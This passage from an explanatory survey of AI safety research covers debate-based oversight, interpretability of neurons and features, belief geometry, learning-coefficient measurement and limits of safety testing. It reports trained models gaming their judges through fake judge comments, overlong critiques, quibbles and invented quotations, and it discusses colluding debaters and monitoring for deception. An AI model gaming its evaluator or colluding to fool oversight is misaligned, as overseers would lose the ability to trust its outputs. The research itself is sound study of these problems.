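Their recipe is easiest to see in logic. Suppose Alice must defend a false claim F. She picks a statement A that might be true or false, and makes two claims: "A is true" and "if A is true, then F is true". Together they imply F. Since F is false, exactly one of them is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing whether A is true. Alice can defend each claim in the same way, which gives four claims, then eight. Exactly one is false each time. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge who checks 50 at random has about a 5% chance of finding the false one.

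The 2018 theorem does not exclude this because a Bob with unlimited computing power would work out which claim is false. A real Bob can know that a claim is false without knowing where the error is. For example, if 91 were prime, dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. It leaves 64, so 91 is not prime, but the test doesn't give its factors, 7 and 13. Bob can quickly find the factors of such a small number by trial. RSA-2048 has 617 digits, and although a computer can easily show that it is not prime, nobody knows how to factor it in a reasonable time. If Alice claims that it has no prime factor below some large number X and none above X, Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot tell which.

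The judge cannot solve the problem by distrusting long arguments, because an honest argument may also be long, and a dishonest opponent can always say that the honest argument must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano thought a judge might learn to spot the trick with prime factors, but they built dishonest arguments that looked honest for every physics question they had been studying.

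They concluded that if debaters have limited computing power, a judge can rely only on arguments that the debaters could have written out in full. In complexity theory, this reduces the problems debate can settle from PSPACE to a class called MA, which is like NP except that the checker may use random numbers and has a small chance of error. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that optimal play might be impossible to compute. The trials showed that people could exploit this in ordinary language, on many questions, in a way that looked like honest argument.

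### Two repairs and their assumptions

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. One debater must write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, and the other looks for a wrong step. An honest debater can then win with a reasonable amount of computing, even against a dishonest one with vastly more.

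The method assumes that a complete argument people can check exists and is short enough for the AI to write. For example, an AI that had written a large program would have to document why every line works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impossible. An AI can take shortcuts that people can't follow, and an argument they can check may be enormously longer than the AI's own reasoning. If its length grew as the square of the number of steps the AI took, a million steps would become a trillion.

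*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to short debates and changes Bob's role. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, only gives the probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and bets on whether his probability is too high or too low. She gains the size of his error if she is right about the direction and loses it if she is wrong. They repeat this with the claim she picked until they reach one that a person can judge.

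Suppose Alice splits a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true and says that exactly one is false. If Alice picks a part at random and bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The part is true nine times out of ten, so on average she gains nothing by hiding the error. But if all ten parts are true and Alice knows it, the same bet gains 0.1 every time.

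The weakness is that Bob can spread his doubt thinly. If an honest argument needs all of 1,000 steps to be right, he can say that exactly one is wrong and give each a 99.9% chance. He has then rejected the whole argument, and Alice can gain only 0.001 by proving him wrong about any one step. The method therefore needs arguments that do not depend on every detail. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if

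chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each supporting claim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. A chain of 1,000 essential steps has ρ = 1,000. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the statement that most of them do has ρ = 4.

Their theorem also assumes that the honest prover knows the answer to every smaller claim. If either condition fails, the judge may reject a true answer. Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice with not much more computing than she uses, so a failed condition makes the method less useful but not less safe. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice a reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, that is about 1/4,000 on a scale where the largest stakes are about 1, so training would have to pick up a very small reward signal.

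The first version of the proof had an error in its definition of stability, which three later co-authors found and corrected. So far, the idea has not worked well in practice. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models to play this game on long reading tasks with checkable answers. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but still describe the outcome as incentive misalignment.

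### Judging language models that debate

Most experiments with language models have used simpler rules. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used reading questions about short stories, each question with one right and one wrong answer. Two models that could read and quote the story argued for opposite answers over several rounds, before a judge who could not read it. Each debate also ran with the answers in the opposite order, because some judges favour the first answer. Model judges got 76% right and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who saw neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, as one would expect from the central claim of 2018.

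Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge may question it. Judges do worse with a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). This comparison may make debate look better than it is, since a real model would not normally argue for an answer it thinks is wrong. Hiding the story from the judge is another difficulty, because a debater can then win by quoting the right sentence. When judges can see all the material, debate has not consistently beaten asking the judge to answer without one.

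*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) dealt with both objections. The judge saw the whole problem, either a programming task or a visual puzzle. One model proposed its own solution, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. In the control, the same model defended its solution without a critic. Debate improved the judge's score, which gave equal weight to right and wrong solutions, by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of five pairs of models. It made no clear difference in the other two.

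Debate helped where the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and where the judge checked the critic's objections instead of summarising them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule. They also found that further rounds after the first critique brought no measurable benefit. One answer and one critique correspond to the third row of the table of complexity classes, so these experiments did not show the extra power that the theory predicts for longer debates.

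*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) directly tested the worry about prior beliefs in five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific topics. About half held a false belief about the topic at the start. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the right one of two statements 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. With a consultant, accuracy fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. When groups of judges cast weighted votes, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

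So debate can change minds in the right direction, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be due to chance. Model judges matter because training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so in practice the judge will usually be a model.

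### Training with debate

These experiments all tested whether a debate helps someone judge, but the 2018 proposal was to use debate for training. An early attempt to train debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) were the first to improve judges' accuracy this way, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, again with reading comprehension questions.

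Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind went further in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

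Without Bob, Alice's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell while her reward kept rising, much as in Gao and colleagues' experiments. She had learned to add fake comments from the judge or Bob, which appeared in about 90% of her solutions by the time training was 30% complete. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The stability matters more than the two extra percentage points, because without an answer key a developer cannot tell when to stop training.

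Simpler remedies did not work. Kenton and colleagues tried showing the judge two solutions side by side and making Alice number her steps, and both did worse than no remedy. In early trials, a critic that did not learn along with Alice also failed to help. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues that conflicts with this last result. It simulated training by picking the best of many attempts, and found that improving the critic as well as the proposer added little.

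Bob did not behave as the researchers had hoped based on the theory. When they did not limit the length of his critiques, he won nearly every debate by writing very long ones, which the judge mistook for good ones. With a limit, he still learned to quibble about the wording of problems, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations. Adding a rebuttal by Alice made this judge more reliable, which is some evidence that more turns of debate help when the judge is weak.

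In a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton partly defend Bob's behaviour. They say that developers will use only Alice's first answer, so Bob can argue as one-sidedly as a lawyer as long as Alice's answers get better. But they accept that limiting the length of his arguments may also stop him from explaining a subtle error. Bob's tricks are also evidence against the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least with this judge. In a separate test, the researchers rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, and he learned to do so only slowly.

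### What is still untested

Theory gave engineers a reason to try a trained opponent, out of the many possible remedies for models that fool their judges. It also turned a vague worry about long arguments into checkable conditions, such as stability. Theorists did not foresee that a judge would be swayed by bold type and long critiques, because their judge was an algorithm without such weaknesses. They knew obfuscation was possible, but only trials with people showed that it was a practical obstacle.

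The successful training experiments used debates of two or three turns, with critiques of at most 150 words. Debates that short avoid most of the obfuscated arguments problem, but they also lose the theory's main advantage, that a judge can check a huge argument by following one path through it. Nobody has yet shown that a trained model can debate honestly in this way when the full argument is too long to write. Researchers also don't know how many important questions have stable arguments. Scientific conclusions that rest on many independent studies probably do, but long proofs and computer programs often fail because of one mistake.

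The gap in ability between judge and debater has also been small. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite could solve 66.7% of the mathematics problems on its own, only eight percentage points below the best model trained with debate. In the oversight games of Engels and colleagues, success became less likely as the gap grew. Mathematics problems also have definite answers. Debate would be most useful for judging research plans or the intentions behind an AI system's actions, where persuasive nonsense may be harder to spot.

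The rules assume that the two debaters are trying to beat each other. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that already had bad aims could cooperate to fool the judge. They recommend starting debate training before a model has such aims, so developers would need a way to know they were starting early enough. The safety case that other researchers have sketched for debate faces the same difficulty. The judge's verdicts cannot resolve it, because colluding debaters would control what the judge saw.

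## How instruments for looking inside networks change theories

A model's answers may hide what it is doing, as when debaters collude. Mechanistic interpretability tries to get around this by examining the computations that produce the answers. Its new instruments have repeatedly changed what researchers believe about neural networks. Researchers have disagreed longest about whether a single neuron has a meaning that a person could write down.

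### Neurons that seemed to mean several things

Most neurons in a language model are in blocks called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). Each neuron computes a number, called its activation, from its inputs. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream, a running total that every layer reads from and adds to. If researchers could label each neuron, they could follow a computation from one label to the next.

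Early results with image models were promising because some neurons clearly detected curves or wheels, but other neurons were baffling. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* retells the best-known example, a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 Google network, that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

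In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published a circuit that seemed to explain why some neurons respond to several unrelated things. A feature for cars passed its signal to several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They thought this saved space. The network could store "car" among neurons used for other things and recover it later, because the two uses rarely interfere. They called this superposition.

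### Three concepts in two dimensions

Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic turned the idea into a theory in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained tiny networks to squeeze a list of concepts into fewer numbers and then recover the list:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x lists the strength of each concept, W compresses that list, and Wᵀ expands it again. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of constants that training can adjust.

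Suppose a network has three concepts but only two dimensions, and b is zero. Each concept has an arrow of length 1, and the arrows are 120 degrees apart, so any two have an overlap of −0.5. The network stores a set of concepts by adding their arrows, and it reads a concept back by measuring how far the total points along that concept's arrow.

| Concepts present | Stored point | Readings | After ReLU |
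|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a single concept perfectly because ReLU removes the false readings. When two concepts are present, it recovers each at half strength, and when all three are present, they cancel out. The alternative is to give two concepts a dimension each and always output zero for the third. If each concept is present independently with probability p, the average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³ for the overlapping arrows and p for the alternative. These errors are 0.004 and 0.05 when p is 5%, and 0.86 and 0.60 when p is 60%, so overlap gives a lower error when concepts are rare.

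The trained networks behaved much like this. A network with two dimensions for five concepts kept only the two most important if all five were usually present. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Two random directions overlap less in a larger space, typically by about 1/√m in m dimensions, which is under 0.02 for 4,096 dimensions. The square of that overlap is 1/m, so the error from overlapping should roughly halve each time the number of dimensions doubles. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT checked this on open models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. According to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*, they measured an exponent of 0.91, where the theory predicts 1.

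That is good evidence that the residual stream holds more concepts than it has dimensions, at least for the tens of thousands of tokens a model has to tell apart. It is much weaker evidence about whether a single MLP neuron holds an arbitrary mixture of concepts, and the later dispute is about those neurons.

### Building an instrument from the theory

If a network stores rare concepts as overlapping directions, a researcher who knew the directions could work out which concepts were present. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to learn them. It takes the model's internal activity x, turns it into a long list of strengths f and rebuilds the activity from a dictionary of directions:

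f = ReLU(Ux + u)

x̂ = Vf + v

loss = |x − x̂|² + c (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The columns of V are the dictionary's elements, and each has length 1. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second part penalises using many elements, and the engineer sets its weight c.

The three arrows show why the second part, the penalty, is necessary. The arrows add up to zero, so strengths of (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 1) and (3, 2, 2) all rebuild the point (1, 0) exactly. Their penalties are c, 4c and 7c, so training favours the first description, which is the right one. But the penalty also makes the instrument slightly underestimate what it measures. With c at 0.1, the lowest loss comes from a strength of 0.95 instead of 1. The instrument also cannot detect all three concepts when they are present at equal strength, because their arrows cancel and the activity is zero.

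Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) with one layer and 512 neurons. Their main dictionary had 4,096 elements, which researchers usually call features. Some responded to Arabic script, others to DNA sequences or to Base64, a way of encoding data as text. A human rater scored features and neurons on a 14-point scale of how well they could be explained. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about the neuron.

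In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal, that the method worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Their largest dictionary had 34 million features. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When they set this feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features concerned flaws in computer code, flattery and deception. Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature for lying does not show that a model lies, since a model needs to represent lying even to read a novel.

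### Trouble with the dictionaries

The features in the dictionaries turned out to depend on the dictionary's size and random starting point, whereas the theory had led people to expect a fixed set of concepts that a good enough instrument would uncover. Bricken and colleagues saw features split as the dictionary grew, so that one feature for Base64 text became three. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of the same model from different random starting points, and only about 30% of the features matched.

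Large dictionaries also had gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list the boroughs of London, but the 34-million-feature dictionary had features for only about 60% of them.

The penalty itself causes a stranger fault. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Whenever the text contains *short*, both are present, and their sum has length 1.41. The penalty is 2c for two separate elements, but only 1.41c for one element that points along the sum. Training therefore tends to produce a *short* element that includes the first letter, and the element for "begins with S" does not activate on that word. David Chanin and colleagues found this pattern in real language models in 2024 and called it absorption. Someone who monitored a feature for deception could miss some cases in the same way without knowing it.

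In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that detectors built from autoencoder features were worse than an ordinary linear probe at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike the training examples. The probe, which used the model's raw activations, was almost perfect. The team gave autoencoders a lower priority afterwards.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of interpretability he once hoped for was probably dead. He no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking. His team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* replaces reverse-engineering with work on specific safety problems. Researchers pick a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for such a problem, and judge a method by how much it helps with that task. They start with the simplest methods, such as prompting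 the model or reading its written reasoning, and design new ones only when those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda described the change as a response to case studies that had influenced his thinking.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that this rule selects methods that improve the measured result, whether or not they produce understanding. Interpretability methods take more resources than methods that treat the model as a closed box, so they survive the comparison only if they improve that result. A commenter on the *Pragmatic Vision* post added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for.

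Proxy tasks protect against methods that only seem to work, as the probe result shows. But a probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, so it cannot find a problem nobody has thought of. Researchers found superposition because they were curious about odd neurons, and no proxy task would have led them to it. By this time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, researchers had stopped hoping for a single technique that would do everything.

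### A return to single neurons

The next challenge came from Nick Cammarata, one of the people who had proposed superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published on 15 October 2026, he argued that he and others had misread the evidence for it, though he calls the essay a working hypothesis. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company that gains if people believe him. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the company was worth $1.25 billion in February.

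Cammarata began with the cat and car neuron. He looked again at the pictures that activated it and saw that they shared a V shape. This explanation's predictions about other pictures held up. Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. He then returned to the car and dog circuit. If the network had stored "car" among the dog neurons, some later neuron should read the combination out, but he found none that did. He knows of no other published circuit of the right kind.

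Cammarata's best experiment was to retrain InceptionV1. In the original network, almost none of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He added architectural improvements that engineers have introduced since, without changing the model's size or training data, and 99% to 100% of them became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The theory of superposition implies that neurons in a smaller network should mix more unrelated things. Instead, they covered broader categories, such as one neuron for all kinds of car. Cammarata himself judged which neurons were easy to interpret, but lenient judging is unlikely to explain a change from almost none to almost all.

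He explains most of the remaining mixtures by what he calls recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron first learns to detect one pattern, then learns related ones that build on it. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

The figures for language models attracted the most attention. GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, has 307,200 neurons. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain them, and by the project's most generous measure about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. According to Hindustan Times, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. For the newer Qwen3-32B, he counts poles, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations separately.

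| Poles in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

AI tools account for part of the change. An AI agent can inspect many examples of what activates a neuron, propose an explanation and run experiments to test it, for thousands of neurons at a time. It can also recognise patterns that a person would miss. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi quotes Cammarata's account of a neuron that responded to "pr", to some Bengali and to apparently random strings in web addresses. The strings were encoded words containing "pr".

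### How much the new figures show

The main worry about the 70% is the criterion rather than chance, since a random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about four percentage points. As thezvi points out, the figures of 1.7% and 90% are not directly comparable, because the second involves a different model, better tools and another definition of success. Cammarata himself says that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one counts as a single thing. *NeuronScope* (2026), a method that sorts a neuron's activations into clusters of meaning, found about five clusters per neuron in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B before a final refinement step. Those five clusters could still be variants of one idea, so the two results may be consistent.

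A common thread is sometimes easy to find. The newsletter Hyperdimensional describes an imaginary neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are made in Italy. It uses the example to support Cammarata's view, but the example also shows a danger, because a clever person or AI can often unify a list after seeing it. A correct explanation should also predict what else the neuron will respond to, as the V shape did.

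Nanda called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thought that it defined a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still looked polysemantic. Hindustan Times reports his more basic objection, that knowing what each neuron does may not be enough. A neuron for pointed objects could have a dangerous role when it fires together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a computation may involve many more than two neurons. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford regards the essay as little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of how top models work.

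Cammarata responds to this kind of worry by arguing that each neuron someone explains limits what its neighbours can mean, so understanding compounds as it does in a crossword. He therefore expects mapping a whole network to be easier than searching for one vague concept such as deception. The larger hope is that this might be most of what interpretability needs, which he calls highly speculative.

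### Tests since the essay

Some support came before Cammarata wrote. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues showed in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons can describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and they used these neurons to trace circuits.

Goodfire published its technical companion on 10 November. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model a component called a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, the experts. They switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron, and other models put the descriptions to work:

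- A judge that had read the description could tell a passage that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- When the researchers switched off a neuron and put simulated activations in its place, they undid 73% of the damage that such a repair could undo.
- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

These tests are much better than a reader's impression because a vague description would fail them. But it is fairly easy to tell an activating passage from random text, and the simulation covers only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

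By the Kaplan scaling formula, the 2.9% rise in loss is roughly what one would expect from making a model a third smaller. Rare behaviour also hardly affects the average loss, so the analysis could lose anything dangerous that depends on weak activations without anyone noticing. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people wanted interpretability to help them anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, but what researchers learn about a neuron depends on the text they show it.

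Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B adds "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. This neuron looks like an arbitrary mixture when judged by the text that activates it, but its output has one simple function. Their result supports Cammarata's general view, but they counted what a neuron does on one occasion, whereas his 90% concerns everything it does.

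*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most direct outside check so far, though it covers a different part of the claim. It uses the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to measure how many neurons 23 open models need for each token. Larger models need a smaller share, falling from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but they have so many more neurons that the number needed rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if almost all of those neurons had clear labels, a person could not read 286,000 labels for each word of an answer. These counts quantify Nanda's objection. inneratom-ai also planned a labelling study to test the 90% figure, but it was still to come at the end of November.

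The case for superposition in individual neurons is now weaker, and the idea that neurons are useless units looks wrong. Researchers don't yet know whether people can understand a whole model by combining what they learn about individual neurons.

### A fractal that mathematics predicted

Belief geometry began with a theory, whereas the previous example began with an odd observation. Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and others have developed since the 1980s, studies what an observer must remember to predict a sequence as well as possible. If a hidden process generates the sequence, the observer must remember how probable it is that the process is in each of its possible states. Theorists call this set of probabilities the belief state.

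Suppose a machine has three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state 90% of the time and moves to each of the others 5% of the time. It then prints a letter, which matches its new state 85% of the time and is each of the other two letters 7.5% of the time. An observer who starts with equal probabilities and sees the letter A now believes the state is A with 85% probability, B with 7.5% and C with 7.5%. To update this belief after the next letter, the observer calculates the probability of each state after the machine's next move, multiplies it by the chance that the state prints that letter, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the next letter is B, the belief becomes 36% A, 59% B and 5% C. If it is another A, the belief in A rises to 97%.

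A belief made up of three probabilities that add up to 1 corresponds to a point in a triangle. Each letter moves every possible belief into a smaller, distorted copy of the triangle near one corner, and the next letter does the same inside that copy. After many letters the points form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. Researchers can calculate this fractal without training a network.

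Adam Shai and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in Their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next letter produced by such a machine. They recorded its internal activity after many different sequences and looked for the flat slice through that activity that best matched the belief states. The fractal appeared in this slice. It was absent before training and became sharper as training went on.

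In this machine, the chances of the next letter already determine the belief, so a network that represented only those chances would contain the same information. The researchers therefore also used a process that prints two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ, and repeats. Here, different beliefs can give the same chances for the next bit but different chances for later ones. The network still represented these beliefs differently, although the information was spread over several layers. So training the network only to predict the next symbol had produced a representation of the more distant future, as the theory predicted.

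It is one of the cleanest successes of predictive theory in the field, but it depends on knowing the process that produced the data. Nobody has written down the hidden process behind English text, so nobody can calculate what shape to look for in a commercial model.

### Measuring a network's complexity while it learns

The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory, which supplied a measuring instrument. The theory starts from the fact that many different parameter settings give a neural network the same behaviour. Counting parameters therefore overstates how complex a trained network is, which is one reason the error bound based on a network's length in bits was useless.

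The local learning coefficient (LLC), written λ, measures complexity by how much room there is around a solution. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

The volume of parameter settings with loss below ε scales as ε^λ for small ε, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. With one parameter w and a loss of w², the range of acceptable values has width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. With a loss of w⁴, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is 1/4. If ε falls by a factor of 10,000, the range shrinks by a factor of 100 in the first case and only 10 in the second. The second solution tolerates larger changes in w and takes less information to specify. A network with d parameters that all mattered separately would have λ = d/2, and real networks have a much smaller λ.

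Watanabe showed that a learner using Bayes' rule, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit, favours the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n

where n is the number of examples. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and a complicated one has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 30. With 1,000 examples the totals are 569 and 697, so the simple solution wins. With 100,000 they are about 50,115 and 49,345, and the complicated one wins. The switch comes at roughly 20,000 examples. This suggests that learning may proceed in jumps, from simple solutions to more accurate but more complex ones.

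Nobody can compute the volume directly for a large network. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimate in 2023. Starting from the trained parameters, they take many small training steps with random noise added, and a pull back towards the start keeps the walk local. Then

estimated λ = (n / ln n) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

With a million examples, n / ln n is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.002 in the loss gives an LLC of about 145. Researchers checked the method on networks without nonlinear steps, for which the exact LLC is known. For other networks, the estimate depends on settings such as the step size, so changes in it during a training run are more reliable than its absolute value.

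In an early use of the LLC, Zhongtian Chen and colleagues (2023) tracked the toy models of superposition, with two dimensions, through training. The networks moved from one arrangement of concepts to another, and at such a transition the loss dropped and the LLC rose, as the formula suggests. In 2024 Jesse Hoogland and colleagues used the LLC to divide the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters into five stages, and ran separate tests to see what changed in them. The model first learned which word tends to follow which, then common phrases, and then the parts of a mechanism for continuing a pattern that had appeared earlier in the text. In a second network, trained on a simple statistical task, the LLC fell late in training while the loss barely changed, which revealed a reorganisation that was not visible in the loss curve.

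A developer could use this to decide when to stop and inspect a model. However, the LLC is a single number, so it can show that something changed but not what. Watanabe's result concerns a Bayesian learner, and how far it applies to gradient descent is still an empirical question.

### A workspace for contents the model can report

Psychology has supplied theories too. In the 1980s Bernard Baars proposed that people become conscious of something when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, through what he called a global workspace. In July 2026 Anthropic described a shared workspace in language models, made up of internal representations that a model can put into words and that its various computations can share.

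Shone and Dunlap's results are consistent with this idea. When they moved the outputs of neurons to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Different parts of a model would need a common format like this to share information. A workspace would give people monitoring a model for safety an obvious place to look. They would miss any computation that never entered the workspace, so they would also need to know how much of the model's reasoning happens elsewhere. The idea does not imply that the models are conscious.

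### Telling a discovery from an artefact

Any instrument can produce patterns that are not in the network being studied. The simplest check is to try it on a network that has learned nothing. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random parameters and found that the usual summary scores often do not distinguish the resulting features from those of trained models. One possible reason is that a random network preserves structure already in the text. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that a feature is part of what a model learned. The fractal of beliefs passed this check because it was absent before training.

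Sometimes a pattern seen in one part of a network comes from another part. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models look unusually selective, and inneratom-ai tested whether the router caused this. In two models, they replaced the router's grouping of tokens with groups from a standard clustering method, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore came from sorting the tokens beforehand. They had not yet run the test on the model that Goodfire studied, where the router depends much less on which token it is handling.

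Researchers can also test a supposed mechanism by changing it and seeing whether behaviour changes as predicted. The Golden Gate Bridge experiment did this, but a large enough change to a model's activations in almost any direction will alter what it writes, so a convincing test compares the effect with that of random changes of the same size. The replacement test in Tigges and colleagues' paper is stricter because the description has to replace the neuron and perform its function.

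Practical tasks with known answers test these instruments more reliably. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that neurons detect harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples, which resembles DeepMind's experience with autoencoders. For steering a model's behaviour, neurons did about as well as trained methods. Neurons also helped show that most of the methods Shone and Dunlap tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge appear only to hide it, a difference that a test of the model's answers can easily miss. In auditing experiments, neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that the researchers had deliberately trained into models, and the researchers had the original models to compare with. An auditor looking for a flaw that arose during ordinary training would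 have neither a planted behaviour to find nor an original model for comparison.

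## What tests can show, and how safety cases fill the gap

An auditor who cannot find a flaw by looking inside a model can still test what the model does. Developers run thousands of tests before releasing a model, but a popular model then receives far more requests than they tested. Even if the model passes every test, statistics limits what a developer can conclude.

### What ten thousand clean tests allow

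Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, for example by giving instructions for making a poison. The chance that n independent tests all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually ask how large p could be before a clean record becomes less than 5% likely:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

If a model passes n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05 (2.996) rounded up. After 10,000 clean tests, a developer can be 95% confident that the model fails at most 3 times in 10,000. At that rate, a billion uses would bring 300,000 failures. The true number may be zero, but 10,000 tests cannot show that. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion uses, the developer would need three billion clean tests.

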